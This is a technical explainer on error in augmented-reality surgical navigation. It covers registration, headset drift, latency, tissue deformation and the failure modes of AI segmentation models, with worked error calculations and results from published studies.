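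Instruments also need calibration. One way to locate the tip is to rest it in a small hollow and swivel the handle around it. When Thabit and colleagues did this with a HoloLens 2 and 5 cm markers, the mean tip error was 1.5 mm with one type of printed pattern and 4.9 mm with another. A room-based optical tracker achieved about 0.7 mm. A manufacturer that changes the pattern therefore needs to measure accuracy again, even if the headset and software stay the same.

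### From marker error to target error

Nobody can locate a marker perfectly, either in the scan or on the patient. The usual name for this error is fiducial localization error (FLE), a fiducial being any marker or landmark used for registration. Its effect on a target depends on how many markers there are and where they sit. The Fitzpatrick-West approximation, as given in MPHY0026's *Registration Metrics*, a page from a University College London course, is

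⟨TRE²⟩ ≈ (⟨FLE²⟩ / *N*) × (1 + ⅓ Σ *d*ₖ² / *f*ₖ²), summed over *k* = 1, 2, 3

- TRE is the target registration error. Angle brackets mean the average over many registrations.
- FLE is the distance between a marker's measured and true positions, combining the errors made in the scan and on the patient.
- *N* is the number of markers.
- The three axes, *k* = 1, 2 and 3, are perpendicular lines through the center of the group of markers, oriented along its principal directions.
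- *d*ₖ is the target's distance from axis *k*.
- *f*ₖ is the root mean square distance of the markers from the same axis.

The 1 in the brackets represents the error in the computed shift, which is the same everywhere. The sum represents the effect of the error in the computed rotation, which grows as the target gets farther from the markers.

With four markers, a localization error of 1 mm, and a target twice as far from each axis as the markers are, each of the three ratios is 4. The mean squared error is then ¼ × (1 + 4) = 1.25 mm², and its square root is about 1.1 mm. The error would be 0.5 mm for a target at the center of the markers and 2.1 mm for one four times as far out as the markers. Adding markers reduces the error slowly, since halving the error of four markers takes 16 with the same spread.

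A localization error of 1 mm is optimistic. *Localization and registration accuracy in image guided neurosurgery* reports errors of 0.5 to 2.0 mm on the images and 1.6 to 3.0 mm on the patients, based on 12 brain surgery patients. If the two errors are independent, the combined localization error is 1.7 to 3.6 mm. With four landmarks and the same distant target, the registration error would be 1.9 to 4.0 mm.

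The formula gives only the mean squared error. *The distribution of target registration error in rigid-body point-based registration* (2001) extends it to the whole distribution, so engineers can also estimate how often a large error will occur. These calculations assume that the body is rigid and that the marker errors are random and independent. These assumptions do not hold when the skin under the markers has slipped.

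### Why a good fit at the markers proves little

After registration, navigation systems typically show the surgeon the fiducial registration error (FRE), which *LARK* (2026), a paper on low-cost surgical tracking, defines as the root mean square distance that remains between the paired markers. A small FRE does not guarantee that the alignment is accurate where the surgeon will operate, because the software calculates the alignment to minimize error at the markers.

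On average, the residual follows

⟨FRE²⟩ = (1 − 2/*N*) ⟨FLE²⟩

With four markers and a 1 mm localization error, the expected residual is 0.7 mm and the error at the example target is 1.1 mm. Removing one marker without changing the spread lowers the residual to 0.6 mm but raises the target error to 1.3 mm.

Fitzpatrick (2009), in *Fiducial registration error and target registration error are uncorrelated*, proved the stronger result that, for a given system with normally distributed marker errors, a patient's residual is, to a first approximation, statistically independent of the target error in that patient. Simulations without the approximation also showed no correlation. An unusually good fit is therefore no reason to expect more accurate guidance than usual, and Fitzpatrick concluded that surgeons should stop judging registrations by the fit.

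In measurements by Thabit and colleagues on a model head, a smaller registration residual came with a larger error at points left out of the registration. With five registration points, an optical tracker had a residual of 1.1 mm and an error of 1.5 mm at the left-out points. With a different arrangement of six points, the residual fell to 0.8 mm, but the error at the left-out points rose to 2.2 mm.

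Errors shared by all the markers are more dangerous still. If the scalp slides by 3 mm and carries every marker with it, the markers can fit perfectly while the whole overlay is 3 mm off. Fitzpatrick's proof covers ordinary random errors, not blunders. So although a small residual is no reason to trust the registration, a very large one is a good reason to repeat it, because it may mean that someone touched the wrong landmark.

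Measuring the error at a target deep inside a patient takes more work. In *Toward augmented reality in laparoscopic liver surgery using electromagnetic tracking*, researchers scanned liver tumors with a tracked ultrasound probe during surgery and compared each tumor's center with the position the navigation system gave. They computed the landmark residual separately.

### Where the surgeon's eye is

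An overlay on a screen needs to match the camera's view, but one in a see-through headset needs to match the view from the wearer's eye, which the headset can only estimate. *Augmenting Performance*, a review of these headsets, distinguishes optical see-through displays, which add the image to a direct view of the world, from video see-through displays, which show the wearer a camera picture. Optical displays need calibration for each wearer's eye positions, while video displays can lag and distort the wearer's sense of space.

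The mismatch can be large because a camera on the forehead sees the patient from a different angle than the surgeon does. *Low-cost augmented reality goggles enable precision fluorescence-guided cancer surgery* describes a test with a second camera in place of the surgeon's eye. Before correction, the image from a forehead camera was 69.5 mm too high or low and 26.5 mm off to the side. After the researchers corrected this for a target 50 cm away, moving the target 10 cm closer or farther produced errors of 15 mm vertically and 5 mm horizontally. Placing the camera at eye level cut the vertical error to 1 mm but left the horizontal error at 5 mm.

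Software can reduce this error if it is given the depth of whatever the wearer is looking at. *See What I Mean?* (2025) tested three such corrections on the HoloLens 2. One uses eye tracking to find the depth at the wearer's point of gaze, which improves the alignment there but misaligns the image elsewhere. This would be awkward for a surgeon watching an instrument and a nearby vessel at once. *Optical See-Through Head-Mounted Displays With Short Focal Distance* (Cutolo, Cattari and colleagues, 2020) instead recommends optics that focus the virtual image at about the wearer's working distance.

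The headset also needs the correct distance between the wearer's pupils, because a wrong value makes the wearer misjudge depth, according to *Registration Techniques for Clinical Applications of Three-Dimensional Augmented Reality Devices*. If one surgeon hands a headset to another without recalibrating it, the second may see the overlay at the wrong depth even though all the software's coordinates are still correct.

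### Drift and blocked views

The overlay can also drift when neither the plan nor the patient has changed. Xiang, Heiselman and Miga (2025), in *Comprehensive mixed reality surgical navigation system for liver surgery*, measured this drift on a HoloLens 2. They anchored a virtual cube above a table and recorded its corners with a tracked stylus before and after one of four disruptions, with 40 trials of each. The wearer walked 7 m away and back, jerked their head sideways, covered the sensors until the headset lost its position, or placed an object in the cube's space for a minute.

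The cube moved by 4.0 mm on average. The direction of movement varied from trial to trial, so the software couldn't correct the drift with a fixed offset. When the researchers added a reference tool with reflective markers and tied the cube's position to it, the average fell to 1.1 mm. During an operation, the reference should be fixed to the patient, since one fixed to the table won't show that the patient has moved.

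Some headsets drift less than others. Xiang and Miga (2026), in *Self-contained intraoperative surface acquisition on a mixed-reality headset*, repeated the four disruptions with a Magic Leap 2 and no external reference, and the median drift stayed below 2 mm. The HoloLens figure is a mean, so the comparison is rough. Another remedy is to repeat the registration during surgery. The method in *Depth-based registration of 3D preoperative models to intraoperative patient anatomy* takes only four seconds, but it was too inaccurate for many operations.

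A reference marker helps only while a camera can see it. In the conventional brain navigation described in *A markerless, real-time, augmented reality-based surgical navigation system for neurosurgical biopsies*, the infrared camera must see an anchor on the patient's head clamp at all times. Staff also have to remove and reattach the anchor when they drape the patient, which could shift it.

When a marker leaves the view, the software by Thabit and colleagues can keep its last known position and rely on the headset's map of the room. This works if only the surgeon has moved, but if the patient moves while the marker is hidden, the overlay stays in its old position. LARK makes tracking more resilient to blocked views with a Kalman filter, which combines new measurements with a prediction from earlier motion. The prediction can cover a short gap in the measurements, but it becomes less reliable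 the longer the gap lasts. The system's fault detection determines whether the surgeon gets a warning.

### Tissue that moves or changes shape

Point and surface matching normally treat the body as rigid, but the liver changes shape during surgery. Surgeons lift the liver, pack material around it and cut the ligaments that hold it in place. In keyhole surgery, they also inflate the abdomen with gas. Even a perfect rigid registration would then misplace parts of the image on the liver.

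Xiang, Heiselman and Miga tested this on a liver model in five deformed states. Rigid alignment left a mean error of 7.4 mm at surface targets. Bending the virtual liver to fit, using surface measurements and a mechanical model of the tissue, reduced the mean error to 3.0 mm. The standard deviation was 2.7 mm, so some targets were much farther off. The experiment did not measure error inside the liver, where a surgeon would most need the overlay to locate tumors and vessels.

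Such a correction depends on accurate surface measurements, which are harder to get from real tissue than from many physical models. Depth cameras time reflected light, and some of that light enters translucent tissue before it returns. In the Magic Leap experiment, the depth camera's errors were 2.6 and 3.1 mm on two opaque plaster livers but 4.8 and 5.3 mm on translucent silicone ones. An AI model that reconstructed the surface from color images was slightly more accurate on silicone but less accurate on plaster. On a pig's liver, the depth camera's error was 4.2 mm and the AI model's was 4.8 mm. Researchers who test only on opaque models will probably overestimate their system's accuracy in a patient.

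Results on flexible tissue vary widely. *Marker-free deformable registration and fusion for augmented reality-guided positive margin localization* (2026) matched removed pieces of tissue to the wounds they came from, with mean errors of 3.72 mm for scalp and 7.63 mm for cheek. In *Advancements and challenges in robotic surgery*, Riad, Hadid and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier study of a robotic heart operation in which the overlay was off by 9.3 to 19.2 mm because the heart had deformed. *Introducing Holographic Surgical Navigation in Pediatric Wilms' Tumor Patients* reports that a team trying to guide the removal of children's kidney tumors with holograms could not achieve adequate registration in five consecutive patients.

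### Latency as distance

If the target moves while the system is still processing its previous position, the overlay trails behind by

displacement = speed × latency

With a latency of 100 ms, a target moving at 20 mm per second is 2 mm away from its overlay. With the 50 ms latency of the TESSA knee system's prototype, it would be 1 mm away. *AI-driven perioperative risk stratification and complication management in craniomaxillofacial surgery* (Chen, Zou and Zheng, 2026) describes a HoloLens 2 system for the face and jaw with a latency of 75 to 100 ms and an average tracking error of 1.55 mm. At 20 mm per second, that latency would add 1.5 to 2 mm of error, roughly as much as the tracking error.

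The jaw system by Yang and Wu was much slower. After the jaw moved, the overlay took a median of 0.805 seconds, and at most 0.961, to complete 90% of the same movement. That may be acceptable if the surgeon waits for the image to settle before cutting, but not if the jaw moves during the cut. Yang and Wu smooth the overlay's motion between updates, which can make it look more up to date than it is, but they point out that smoothing doesn't shorten the delay.

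A surgeon who turns their head at 10 degrees per second sweeps their line of sight across a patient half a meter away at about 87 mm per second. In an optical see-through headset, the surgeon sees the patient without delay, so any lag in redrawing the overlay misaligns it with the body. A video display can keep the two aligned by delaying the view of the patient by the same amount, but the surgeon then also sees the instruments late.

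Developers can compensate for some latency by forecasting motion. *Towards a zero-shot low-latency navigation for open surgery augmented reality applications* (Schwimmbeck, Khajarian and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to open liver surgery. Forecasts should work better for breathing, which repeats, than for a sudden push from a surgeon's hand.

### An error budget

Engineers can combine independent random errors by adding their squares and taking the square root. Here is a hypothetical error budget for a headset, starting from the four-marker example.

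| Source | Typical error | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| Registration at the target | 1.1 mm | 1.25 |
| Tracking and instrument calibration | 1.0 mm | 1.00 |
| Display and the wearer's perception | 1.5 mm | 2.25 |
| Drift and tissue movement | 2.0 mm | 4.00 |
| Total | 2.9 mm | 8.50 |

The largest error contributes most to the total. Halving the 2 mm error would reduce the total to 2.3 mm, while eliminating the 1 mm tracking error would reduce it only to 2.7 mm. A manufacturer that advertises better cameras may therefore have reduced the error that contributes least.

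This total is plausible for a rigid target. When Thabit and colleagues had people insert a mock needle into a model head, perception accounted for 1 to 1.5 mm of error, and the complete system was off by 2 to 3 mm.

The square-root rule assumes that errors partly cancel. In the worst case, they all point the same way, and the four errors in the table add up to 5.6 mm. Latency is also an exception, because it always makes the overlay trail behind a moving target. A lag of 2 mm raises the typical total to 3.5 mm while the target is moving and has no effect once it stops.

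An end-to-end test can also miss a faulty component. In a shoulder experiment, *Evaluation of augmented reality guidance for glenoid pin placement* found that registration error exceeded the limits of 2 mm and 2 degrees, yet the drilled pins were closer to the plan than that error suggested. The researchers suspect that users compensated with experience and knowledge of the anatomy. A less experienced surgeon might follow the overlay exactly, so manufacturers need to test the parts as well as the complete system.

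### What clinical studies have measured

*Augmented Reality in Navigated Surgery* (Nicolai, Tabernée Heijtmeijer et al., 2026) reviews 61 clinical studies of headset guidance, published between 2018 and July 2025. They covered 1,547 patients, 1,033 of whom had surgery with augmented reality. Only two of the studies were randomized controlled trials, while 27 were case reports and ten were case series. The review excluded endoscopes, microscopes and robots, so its figures don't apply to a system such as TESSA.

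The mean positional error was 2.58 mm (range 0.8 to 13.0 mm), and the mean angular error was 1.26 degrees (range 0.59 to 7.3 degrees). An angular error of 1.26 degrees would move the far end of a 50 mm screw by about 1.1 mm. These errors are broadly similar to those of established navigation systems.

But the positional figure comes from 27 studies with 186 patients, fewer than one in five of those treated with augmented reality. The angular figure comes from eight studies with 175 patients. Nicolai and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low in 51 studies, low in nine, moderate in one and high in none. They did not attempt a meta-analysis because the studies' methods and even their definitions of accuracy differed too much, and they warn against taking the pooled numbers as a sign of robustness.

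Augmented reality was consistently more accurate than freehand surgery. But robotic guidance was significantly more accurate than augmented reality in a spine study with 104 patients in the augmented reality group, and a study of total hip replacement found no significant difference between augmented reality and X-ray guidance. A hospital that already has a good navigation system can't assume that a headset will improve surgical accuracy.

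At least 34 of the studies used a HoloLens, and Microsoft will end support for the HoloLens 2 after 2027 and has not announced a successor. Drift, optics and cameras differ between headsets, so developers who switch will have to repeat most of the accuracy tests.

### Why a mean is not a safety limit

The review's mean error, like TruDi's accuracy specification, sets no upper limit. If the errors again follow the same bell curve on all three axes, with standard deviation σ, the mean distance from the target is about 1.60σ. A mean of 2.58 mm then gives a σ of about 1.62 mm. One measurement in twenty would be off by more than about 4.5 mm (2.80σ), and one in a hundred by more than about 5.4 mm.

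Only an error toward a vessel can injure it. If an artery lies 4 mm to one side of the planned path, the error would reach it in about one operation in 150. If the artery is 2 mm away, the error would reach it in about one in nine.

Real errors may well be worse than this calculation suggests. The review's mean pools accurate and inaccurate systems, so large errors are more common than a single bell curve predicts. Errors also differ between axes. *Augmented Reality Surgical Navigation System Integrated with Deep Learning* (Chiou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites a headset experiment with errors of 1.55, 1.71 and 2.84 mm on the three axes. If the largest error is toward a nerve, an average over all directions understates the risk.

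A system can meet an error limit on average and still miss it in individual trials. *Clinical integration and workflow optimization of an augmented reality system* reports a mean error of 2.2 mm in a small bench test of a system that helps surgeons find blood vessels in abdominal tissue, but the error was 3 mm or more in two of the ten trials. Ten trials are far too few to reveal an error that occurs once in a hundred operations.

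### How accurate different operations need to be

Fifteen studies in the Nicolai review stated an acceptable limit for error, either in advance or in their reports, and all of them met it. None of their positional limits exceeded 5 mm, so the errors of up to 13 mm presumably came from studies that had set no limit.

| Surgery | Accuracy the reviewed studies aimed for | What researchers have measured |
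|---|---|---|
| Spine | Screw no more than 2 mm outside the bone | 90.5% to 100% of screws acceptable in four patient groups |
| Brain | 2 to 5 mm | Mean of 2.1 mm in six tumor patients |
| Jaw and face | 1 to 5 mm | Medians of 4.05 to 7.10 mm on the printed jaw |
| Soft tissue | No stated limit | Mean of 3.0 mm on a corrected liver model, 9.3 to 19.2 mm in a heart operation |

The spine figures look best partly because surgeons grade whether a screw stays inside the pedicle, a short bridge of bone next to the spinal canal, rather than how closely it follows the plan. A screw in a wide pedicle can be several millimeters off and still get the top grade, while the same error in a narrow one could injure a nerve. By this kind of grading, *Innovative Pedicle Screw Insertion with Mixed Reality Technology Improves Insertion Accuracy* found clinically relevant deviations in 0.83% of screws with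 mixed reality and 3.1% without it. But Nicolai and colleagues also cite a study of CT-based navigation without augmented reality in which 97.1% of 1,082 screws were acceptable, so good results don't require a headset.

In brain surgery, an error of 5 mm may be acceptable for reaching a large tumor but far too large beside the optic nerve. The six-patient result from *Real-time augmented reality navigation in brain glioma resection* is within the stated range, but it is a mean from a small pilot study without a control group. In jaw surgery, the surgeon must restore the bite as well as avoid nerves, and the results with limited exposure do not meet even the loosest accuracy target.

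Soft tissue is the hardest case because the required accuracy depends on how much healthy tissue the surgeon can remove around a tumor. With a 10 mm margin, a 3 mm error may be tolerable, but a 10 mm error could send the cut through the tumor. A single accuracy limit for all surgery would be too strict for some operations and dangerously loose for others. It makes more sense to base each limit on the distance between the planned path and the nearest structure the surgeon must not injure.

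### Requirements for placement

No finite test can establish the largest error that will ever occur, so a worst-case requirement needs an error limit and an acceptable chance of exceeding it. The 99% figure below is suitable when an error could cause a serious but treatable injury. The figure should be higher when an error could cause a stroke.

1. **Error at the target.** For each procedure, the manufacturer sets a maximum target registration error before testing, based on the distance to the nearest critical structure. Tests show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of registrations stay within it, for instance through 299 independent registrations without a single miss. An independent instrument measures the error of the complete system at points not used for registration, at the greatest intended depth and with tissue deformed as it would be in surgery. The manufacturer reports the largest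 error and every failed registration.
2. **Accuracy display.** The system never presents the marker residual as its accuracy. If it displays an accuracy figure, this is an estimate for the target, such as the 95% confidence region in *Visual display for surgical targeting*.
3. **Drift.** After the wearer walks away and back, turns the head quickly, covers the sensors or changes the scene, the overlay stays within 2 mm of its earlier position relative to the patient in each of 40 trials per disruption. If the error budget allows less than 2 mm for drift, the smaller figure applies.
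4. **Latency.** The manufacturer measures the time from a movement of the target to the corrected overlay. The longest latency, multiplied by the fastest movement expected during the guided step, stays within the displacement that the error budget allows. For an allowance of 1 mm and a target moving at 20 mm per second, the longest acceptable latency is 50 ms.

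## When the AI model misreads the anatomy

A perfectly placed overlay is still wrong if it shows the wrong anatomy. If a segmentation model leaves an artery out of the surgical plan, better tracking won't correct the omission.

AI models can outline anatomy in the scan, label organs and instruments in live video, and help align the scan with the video. A mistake in any of these tasks can produce an overlay that is wrong but still looks clean and sharp to the surgeon.

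### How doubt disappears from the picture

A CT scan consists of voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. For each voxel, a segmentation model calculates a probability for each label, such as 55% artery, 40% vein and 5% lung tissue. The software typically keeps only the most probable label, groups neighboring voxels that share it, and wraps a smooth surface around each group. The surgeon then sees an artery in the same red as one that the model labeled with 99% probability.

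Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Patients-specific virtual surgical navigation for lung segmentectomy*, tested an AI system that builds models of the lung's vessels and airways from CT scans. Surgeons used it to plan the removal of small parts of the lung in 34 patients at two hospitals. Their plans had the right number of arteries to divide in 94.1% of patients and the right number of veins in 91.2%, compared with 50.0% and 61.8% when the same surgeons planned from ordinary CT images. A surgeon and a radiologist had reviewed the models, but the number of arteries was still wrong in two patients and the number of veins in three. A correct count also doesn't prove that the model showed every vessel in the right place.

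Small vessels are harder for AI models to identify than large ones. *Advances in the Application of Three‐Dimensional Reconstruction in Thoracic Surgery*, a review, cites a deep-learning system with an accuracy of 96.3% for the large veins of the lung's lobes but 79.7% for the smaller arteries of its segments.

In live video, the model labels the pixels of each frame as it arrives, so nobody can review the outlines before the surgeon sees them. An instrument's outline may leave out the tip or extend into the tissue behind it, and the mistake carries over to any software that uses the outline to track the instrument.

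An error in an AI model that helps with alignment can shift the whole overlay. *Preoperative-to-intraoperative Liver Registration for Laparoscopic Surgery via Latent-Grounded Correspondence Constraints* (2026) describes a common method for the liver. The AI model finds landmarks in the video, and the software searches for the camera position from which the same landmarks on a 3D liver model from the scan would line up with those in the video. If the AI model marks the wrong edge as a landmark, the software can find a camera position that fits that edge.

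Other methods match the model to the liver's visible surface instead. The camera usually shows only part of the liver, and a smooth patch may fit several places on the model. Single-lens video also doesn't show the liver's size. Feng, Loza-Galindo and colleagues (2026), in *Landmark-Free and Scale-Blind Multi-View Registration*, deal with this by calculating several candidate alignments, including some that turn the liver by 180 degrees, and choosing the one whose surface fits best. On synthetic data, using several views and candidates raised the success rate from 38.4% to 77% under strict accuracy criteria. Feng and colleagues also warn that an alignment can match the liver's silhouette in the views used to compute it while its depth is mirrored or flattened. A surgeon could then see an outline that follows the liver's edge but a tumor at the wrong depth.

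### Why a high score can hide a missing vessel

Developers usually report a Dice score, which measures the overlap between the model's segmentation *A* and a reference *B*, typically an expert's outline:

Dice = 2 |*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|)

The vertical bars stand for volume, or for the number of pixels in a flat image. A score of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no overlap. Some researchers report intersection over union (IoU), the overlap divided by the combined area. IoU is stricter, so a Dice score of 0.80 corresponds to an IoU of 0.67.

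Suppose that a liver has a volume of 1,500 ml, including a 3 ml vessel, and that the model labels all of it as liver tissue. The reference contains 1,497 ml of liver tissue, and the Dice score is

2 × 1,497 / (1,500 + 1,497) ≈ 0.999

The score for the vessel alone would be 0. Averaging the scores across structures can also hide this failure. If nine other structures score 0.99 each, the average including the missing vessel is still 0.89.

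Real results show the same pattern. *RobustSurg* (Ali, Richards and colleagues, 2025) tested a standard model on gallbladder surgery images from the hospital that supplied its training data. The model labeled 97.8% of the pixels correctly, but its IoU for the hepatic vein was only 56%.

The Hausdorff distance measures the worst disagreement between two surfaces. For every point on one surface, the software finds the nearest point on the other, then repeats this in the opposite direction and takes the largest distance:

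*H*(*A*, *B*) = max { maxₐ min_b |*a* − *b*|, max_b minₐ |*a* − *b*| }

Here *a* and *b* are points on the surfaces of *A* and *B*. If part of the missing vessel's wall is 40 mm from the nearest surface in the model, the Hausdorff distance is at least 40 mm, which makes the mistake obvious even though it wasn't apparent from the Dice score.

A single stray voxel can also produce a large Hausdorff distance, so researchers often report the 95th percentile instead of the maximum, but this can hide the vessel again. If the 3 ml vessel is 6 mm wide, its wall has an area of about 20 cm². The outer surface of a 1,500 ml liver is at least 630 cm², so the vessel's wall is at most about 3% of the total, within the 5% that the 95th percentile ignores.

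Neither measure accounts for where the surgeon will cut. As with placement error, the most useful measure for surgery is the largest error near each critical structure, with any structure the model misses entirely counted as a failure.

### Patients and images unlike the training data

Models often do worse under distribution shift, a difference between their training data and the data they are used on. In surgery, this can happen when, for example, another hospital's scanner produces different contrast, or an earlier operation has left scars or removed a landmark. Lee and colleagues excluded patients with previous lung surgery and those whose scans were too poor for a reliable reconstruction, so their results don't show how the system would perform on either group.

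Unusual anatomy is a particular concern because it is often why surgeons want guidance. The review *Emerging technologies in thoracic surgery* reports that AI systems have correctly classified 97% to 98% of the lung's segmental airways and vessels in selected groups of patients. But models trained on typical anatomy may misclassify small or abnormal branches, and the review warns that trusting such a model uncritically could make the operation riskier.

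Video also changes from minute to minute, so a model can receive images it can't handle even when nobody has tampered with the video. Electric cutting tools make smoke, wet tissue reflects the light, and blood covers both tissue and instruments. For *Benchmarking Endoscopic Surgical Image Restoration and Beyond* (2025), surgeons searched videos of 414 patients from two sites and selected 3,113 obscured frames: 2,127 with smoke, 849 with fog and 137 with splashes on the lens.

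### How much performance drops

Ali and colleagues trained models on 80% of a set of 8,080 images from Strasbourg and tested them on images from two hospitals in Germany. The standard model's mean Dice score was 92.5% on Strasbourg images it had not trained on, but 58.0% and 55.5% at the German hospitals. These averages cover 13 structures in Strasbourg and eight in Germany, so comparing one structure at a time is safer. The IoU for the gallbladder fell from 93% to 46% and 26%. The models also confused two types of instrument, which Ali and colleagues attribute to differences between manufacturers.

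The drop probably overstates the effect of changing hospitals. Ali and colleagues split the Strasbourg images at random, so the training and test sets could contain nearly identical frames from the same operation, which would inflate the Strasbourg score. Each German hospital contributed only 150 images from one operation. Even so, a model that finds the gallbladder this poorly is not ready to guide a surgeon. The researchers' own method, designed for unfamiliar hospitals, raised the mean Dice scores to 61.4% and 64.3%, but its IoU for the gallbladder was still only 47% and 28%.

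In a comparison between hospitals, the patient, camera, surgeon and instruments all change at once. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SegSTRONG-C*, isolated the effect of the image by having a surgical robot repeat its movements exactly in front of animal tissue. They recorded each sequence in clean conditions, with smoke from a fog machine, with fake blood and with the camera light turned down. They trained models to outline the robot's instruments using only the clean video.

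| What changed | Measure | Familiar images | Changed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, gallbladder | IoU | 93% | 46% and 26% |
| Hospital, liver | IoU | 95% | 63% and 53% |
| Smoke, instruments | Dice | 0.970 | 0.884 |
| Fake blood, instruments | Dice | 0.970 | 0.752 |
| Low light, instruments | Dice | 0.970 | 0.678 |

The instrument results are for nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation method. Another network, UNet++, scored the same on clean video but much higher with blood, at 0.931, so scores on clean images poorly predicted which model would handle blood better. Models sometimes labeled white smoke as an instrument, whereas blood made them miss parts of real instruments. Ding and colleagues tested on only three sequences, with one arrangement of robot and camera, so these drops may be larger or smaller in real operations.

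Similar problems occur in other kinds of surgery and with other kinds of model. *Bootstrapping Vision-Language Model for Hysteroscopic Surgical Scene Segmentation* (2026) compares seven models on images of the inside of the uterus from an external test site. Their Dice scores ranged from 55.2% for U-Net, a long-established design, to 78.3% for the model the paper proposes. *On the Robustness of Temporal Vision-Language Models for Surgical Endoscopy Videos* (2026) tests three models that interpret video clips using text prompts. In the worst cases, their performance could collapse when clips contained faults such as blur, smoke or lost data packets, but training on a few extra examples helped substantially.

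Tests on data from outside the developers' own hospital (external validation) or from several hospitals (multicenter validation) are rare for navigation models. In a review of AI in keyhole and robotic surgery, Gorini, de la Plaza Llamas and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastrointestinal Surgery*, found 11 studies of augmented reality and navigation. Four tested feasibility during operations, but none included either kind of validation. Of 51 studies that detected anatomy or instruments, only three reported external validation. Efstathiou, Charitaki and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Tools Across the Hepato-Pancreato-Biliary Surgical Pathway*, also found limited external validation in 38 studies of liver, pancreas and bile duct surgery. Both searches ended in June 2025 and may have missed manufacturers' unpublished tests, but a hospital that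 relies on published research usually cannot tell how well a navigation model will work on its own patients.

### Training on more varied data

One remedy is to train the model on the conditions it will meet. Ding and colleagues closed the performance gap in smoke by adding smoky frames equal to 20% of the clean training set. Closing the gap for blood required about 80%. In low light, training on dark images raised UNet++'s score from 0.782 to 0.940, but it did not return to 0.970, probably because the dark images had lost some of the information. Making the networks larger improved performance negligibly.

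Developers can also simulate smoke, blood and darkness by altering clean images. This raised UNet++'s score in smoke from 0.866 to 0.942. But Ding and colleagues note that the best teams in their competition knew which conditions to prepare for. The teams' methods may not work as well on problems nobody thought to simulate.

Training on many kinds of operation can help too. *ATLAS* (2026) reports that a model trained this way matched a specialized model's Dice score on that model's own dataset, the same Strasbourg images that Ali and colleagues used. But gallbladder removal was the best-represented operation in the training data, so the model may do worse on other operations. The training videos also came with little information about the patients or hospitals, so it is hard to tell which groups the model has learned from.

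More varied data makes errors less likely, but it doesn't guarantee any error rate. For that, developers need to measure the errors.

### Calibrated confidence

A model's confidence is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its labels are correct. For example, about 90% of the voxels it labels with 90% confidence should be correct. Developers can improve calibration by comparing confidence with accuracy on a separate set of patients and then adjusting the probabilities.

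A calibrated model can still be confident where it is wrong. If a voxel is one cubic millimeter, the 1,500 ml liver contains 1.5 million voxels, of which 3,000 belong to the vessel. A model that labels every voxel as liver tissue with 99.8% confidence is perfectly calibrated on this patient, because 99.8% of its labels are correct, but it mislabels the entire vessel with that same confidence.

A model's confidence is even less reliable when the images are degraded. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Pham, Cao and Huynh (2026) applied six kinds of digital damage, including blur, noise and compression, to video of robotic surgery at five levels of severity. They tested whether a measure of the model's uncertainty would rank a badly outlined frame as riskier than a well outlined one. It did so 59% of the time across all the damaged frames, but only 37% to 51% of the time within single levels of severity.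 Guessing would be right half the time, so a surgeon trying to spot bad outlines at a given level of damage would do about as well without the measure.

### Margins with a stated error rate

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put a margin around its answers. Unlike calibrated confidence, it comes with a mathematical guarantee, and it works even if the model's own probabilities are poor. *Conformal Prediction for Image Segmentation Using Morphological Prediction Sets* (2025) applies the idea by enlarging a segmentation until it covers the true structure. In a simple version for a blood vessel, the developer would:

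1. Collect scans from, say, 99 patients whose vessels experts have outlined and whom the model has not trained on.
2. Run the model on each scan and find the smallest margin that would make its segmentation cover the whole vessel.
3. Sort the 99 margins from smallest to largest and take the 95th.
4. Add that margin to the model's segmentation for every new patient.

With *n* patients and an accepted error rate α, the developer sorts the margins from smallest to largest and uses the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If the 95th margin is 4 mm, a surgeon who stays outside the enlarged outline has at least a 95% probability of avoiding the vessel as the experts would have drawn it. This probability accounts for segmentation errors, but not for registration or tracking errors.

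The guarantee requires the new patient to be exchangeable with the 99 earlier ones, which roughly means that they could all have come from the same population in any order. The guarantee fails if the developer collects the margins at one hospital and sells the system to another with different scanners or patients. The formula still produces 4 mm, but the true coverage might be 70%, and the calculation would not reveal this. Treating 99 frames from one operation as 99 patients also breaks the assumption.

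*Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) describes a version of conformal prediction that limits the average share of a structure's pixels that the segmentation misses. With a 5% limit, the model could still miss a 3 ml branch of a 60 ml vessel network in every patient. *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a method that instead shrinks the segmentation to limit what it wrongly includes. Surgeons could use both, with an enlarged outline for a vessel they must avoid and a reduced one for tissue they can safely remove.

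High coverage can make the margin too wide to be useful. In phantom tests reported in *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (2026), reaching 95% coverage required marking an average of 16.8% of voxels as ambiguous, compared with 3.1% for 90% coverage and 0.2% for 80%. The share at 95% also varied greatly between phantoms.

### When the average guarantee misses the difficult cases

Even when the patients are exchangeable, the promised error rate is an average. *When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) shows what this can mean in gallbladder removal. Before clipping anything, the surgeon should establish the "critical view of safety", which includes seeing exactly two structures entering the gallbladder. This helps the surgeon avoid cutting the bile duct by mistake. The researchers built a check that uses the 90 seconds of video before the first clip to either confirm the view or prompt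 the surgeon to verify it.

Three experts had rated each video. The researchers set the check to wrongly confirm no more than 10% of inadequate views on average. On 300 test videos from 18 countries, it wrongly confirmed 25 of 238 inadequate views, or 10.5%, close to the intended limit. But in 39 of those 238 videos, one expert had considered the view adequate and the other two had not. The check wrongly confirmed eight of these, or 21%.

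A better model can make this worse. If it recognizes clearly inadequate views more reliably, the developer can loosen the threshold until the model again wrongly confirms 10% of all inadequate views, and more of those errors will be disputed cases. In the training videos, disputed cases made up 27% of the inadequate views. At a fixed 10% average, halving the error rate on clear cases from 6% to 3% raises the rate on disputed ones from 21% to 29%. Xiang and colleagues proved that this happens when one model is simply a less noisy version of another, but real models can differ in other ways. On the test videos, for example, their less accurate model wrongly confirmed 12 disputed cases, which was more than the better model did.

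Their remedy was to set a separate limit for each group that matters, including disputed videos and videos from particular countries and equipment vendors, and to choose a threshold that met all the limits with 90% confidence. The check then wrongly confirmed only two of the 39 disputed videos, but it also confirmed only 10% of the adequate views in time, down from 35%. Because most of the videos showed inadequate views, seven out of 15 confirmations were wrong, even though a manufacturer could truthfully advertise a false-confirmation rate of 3%.

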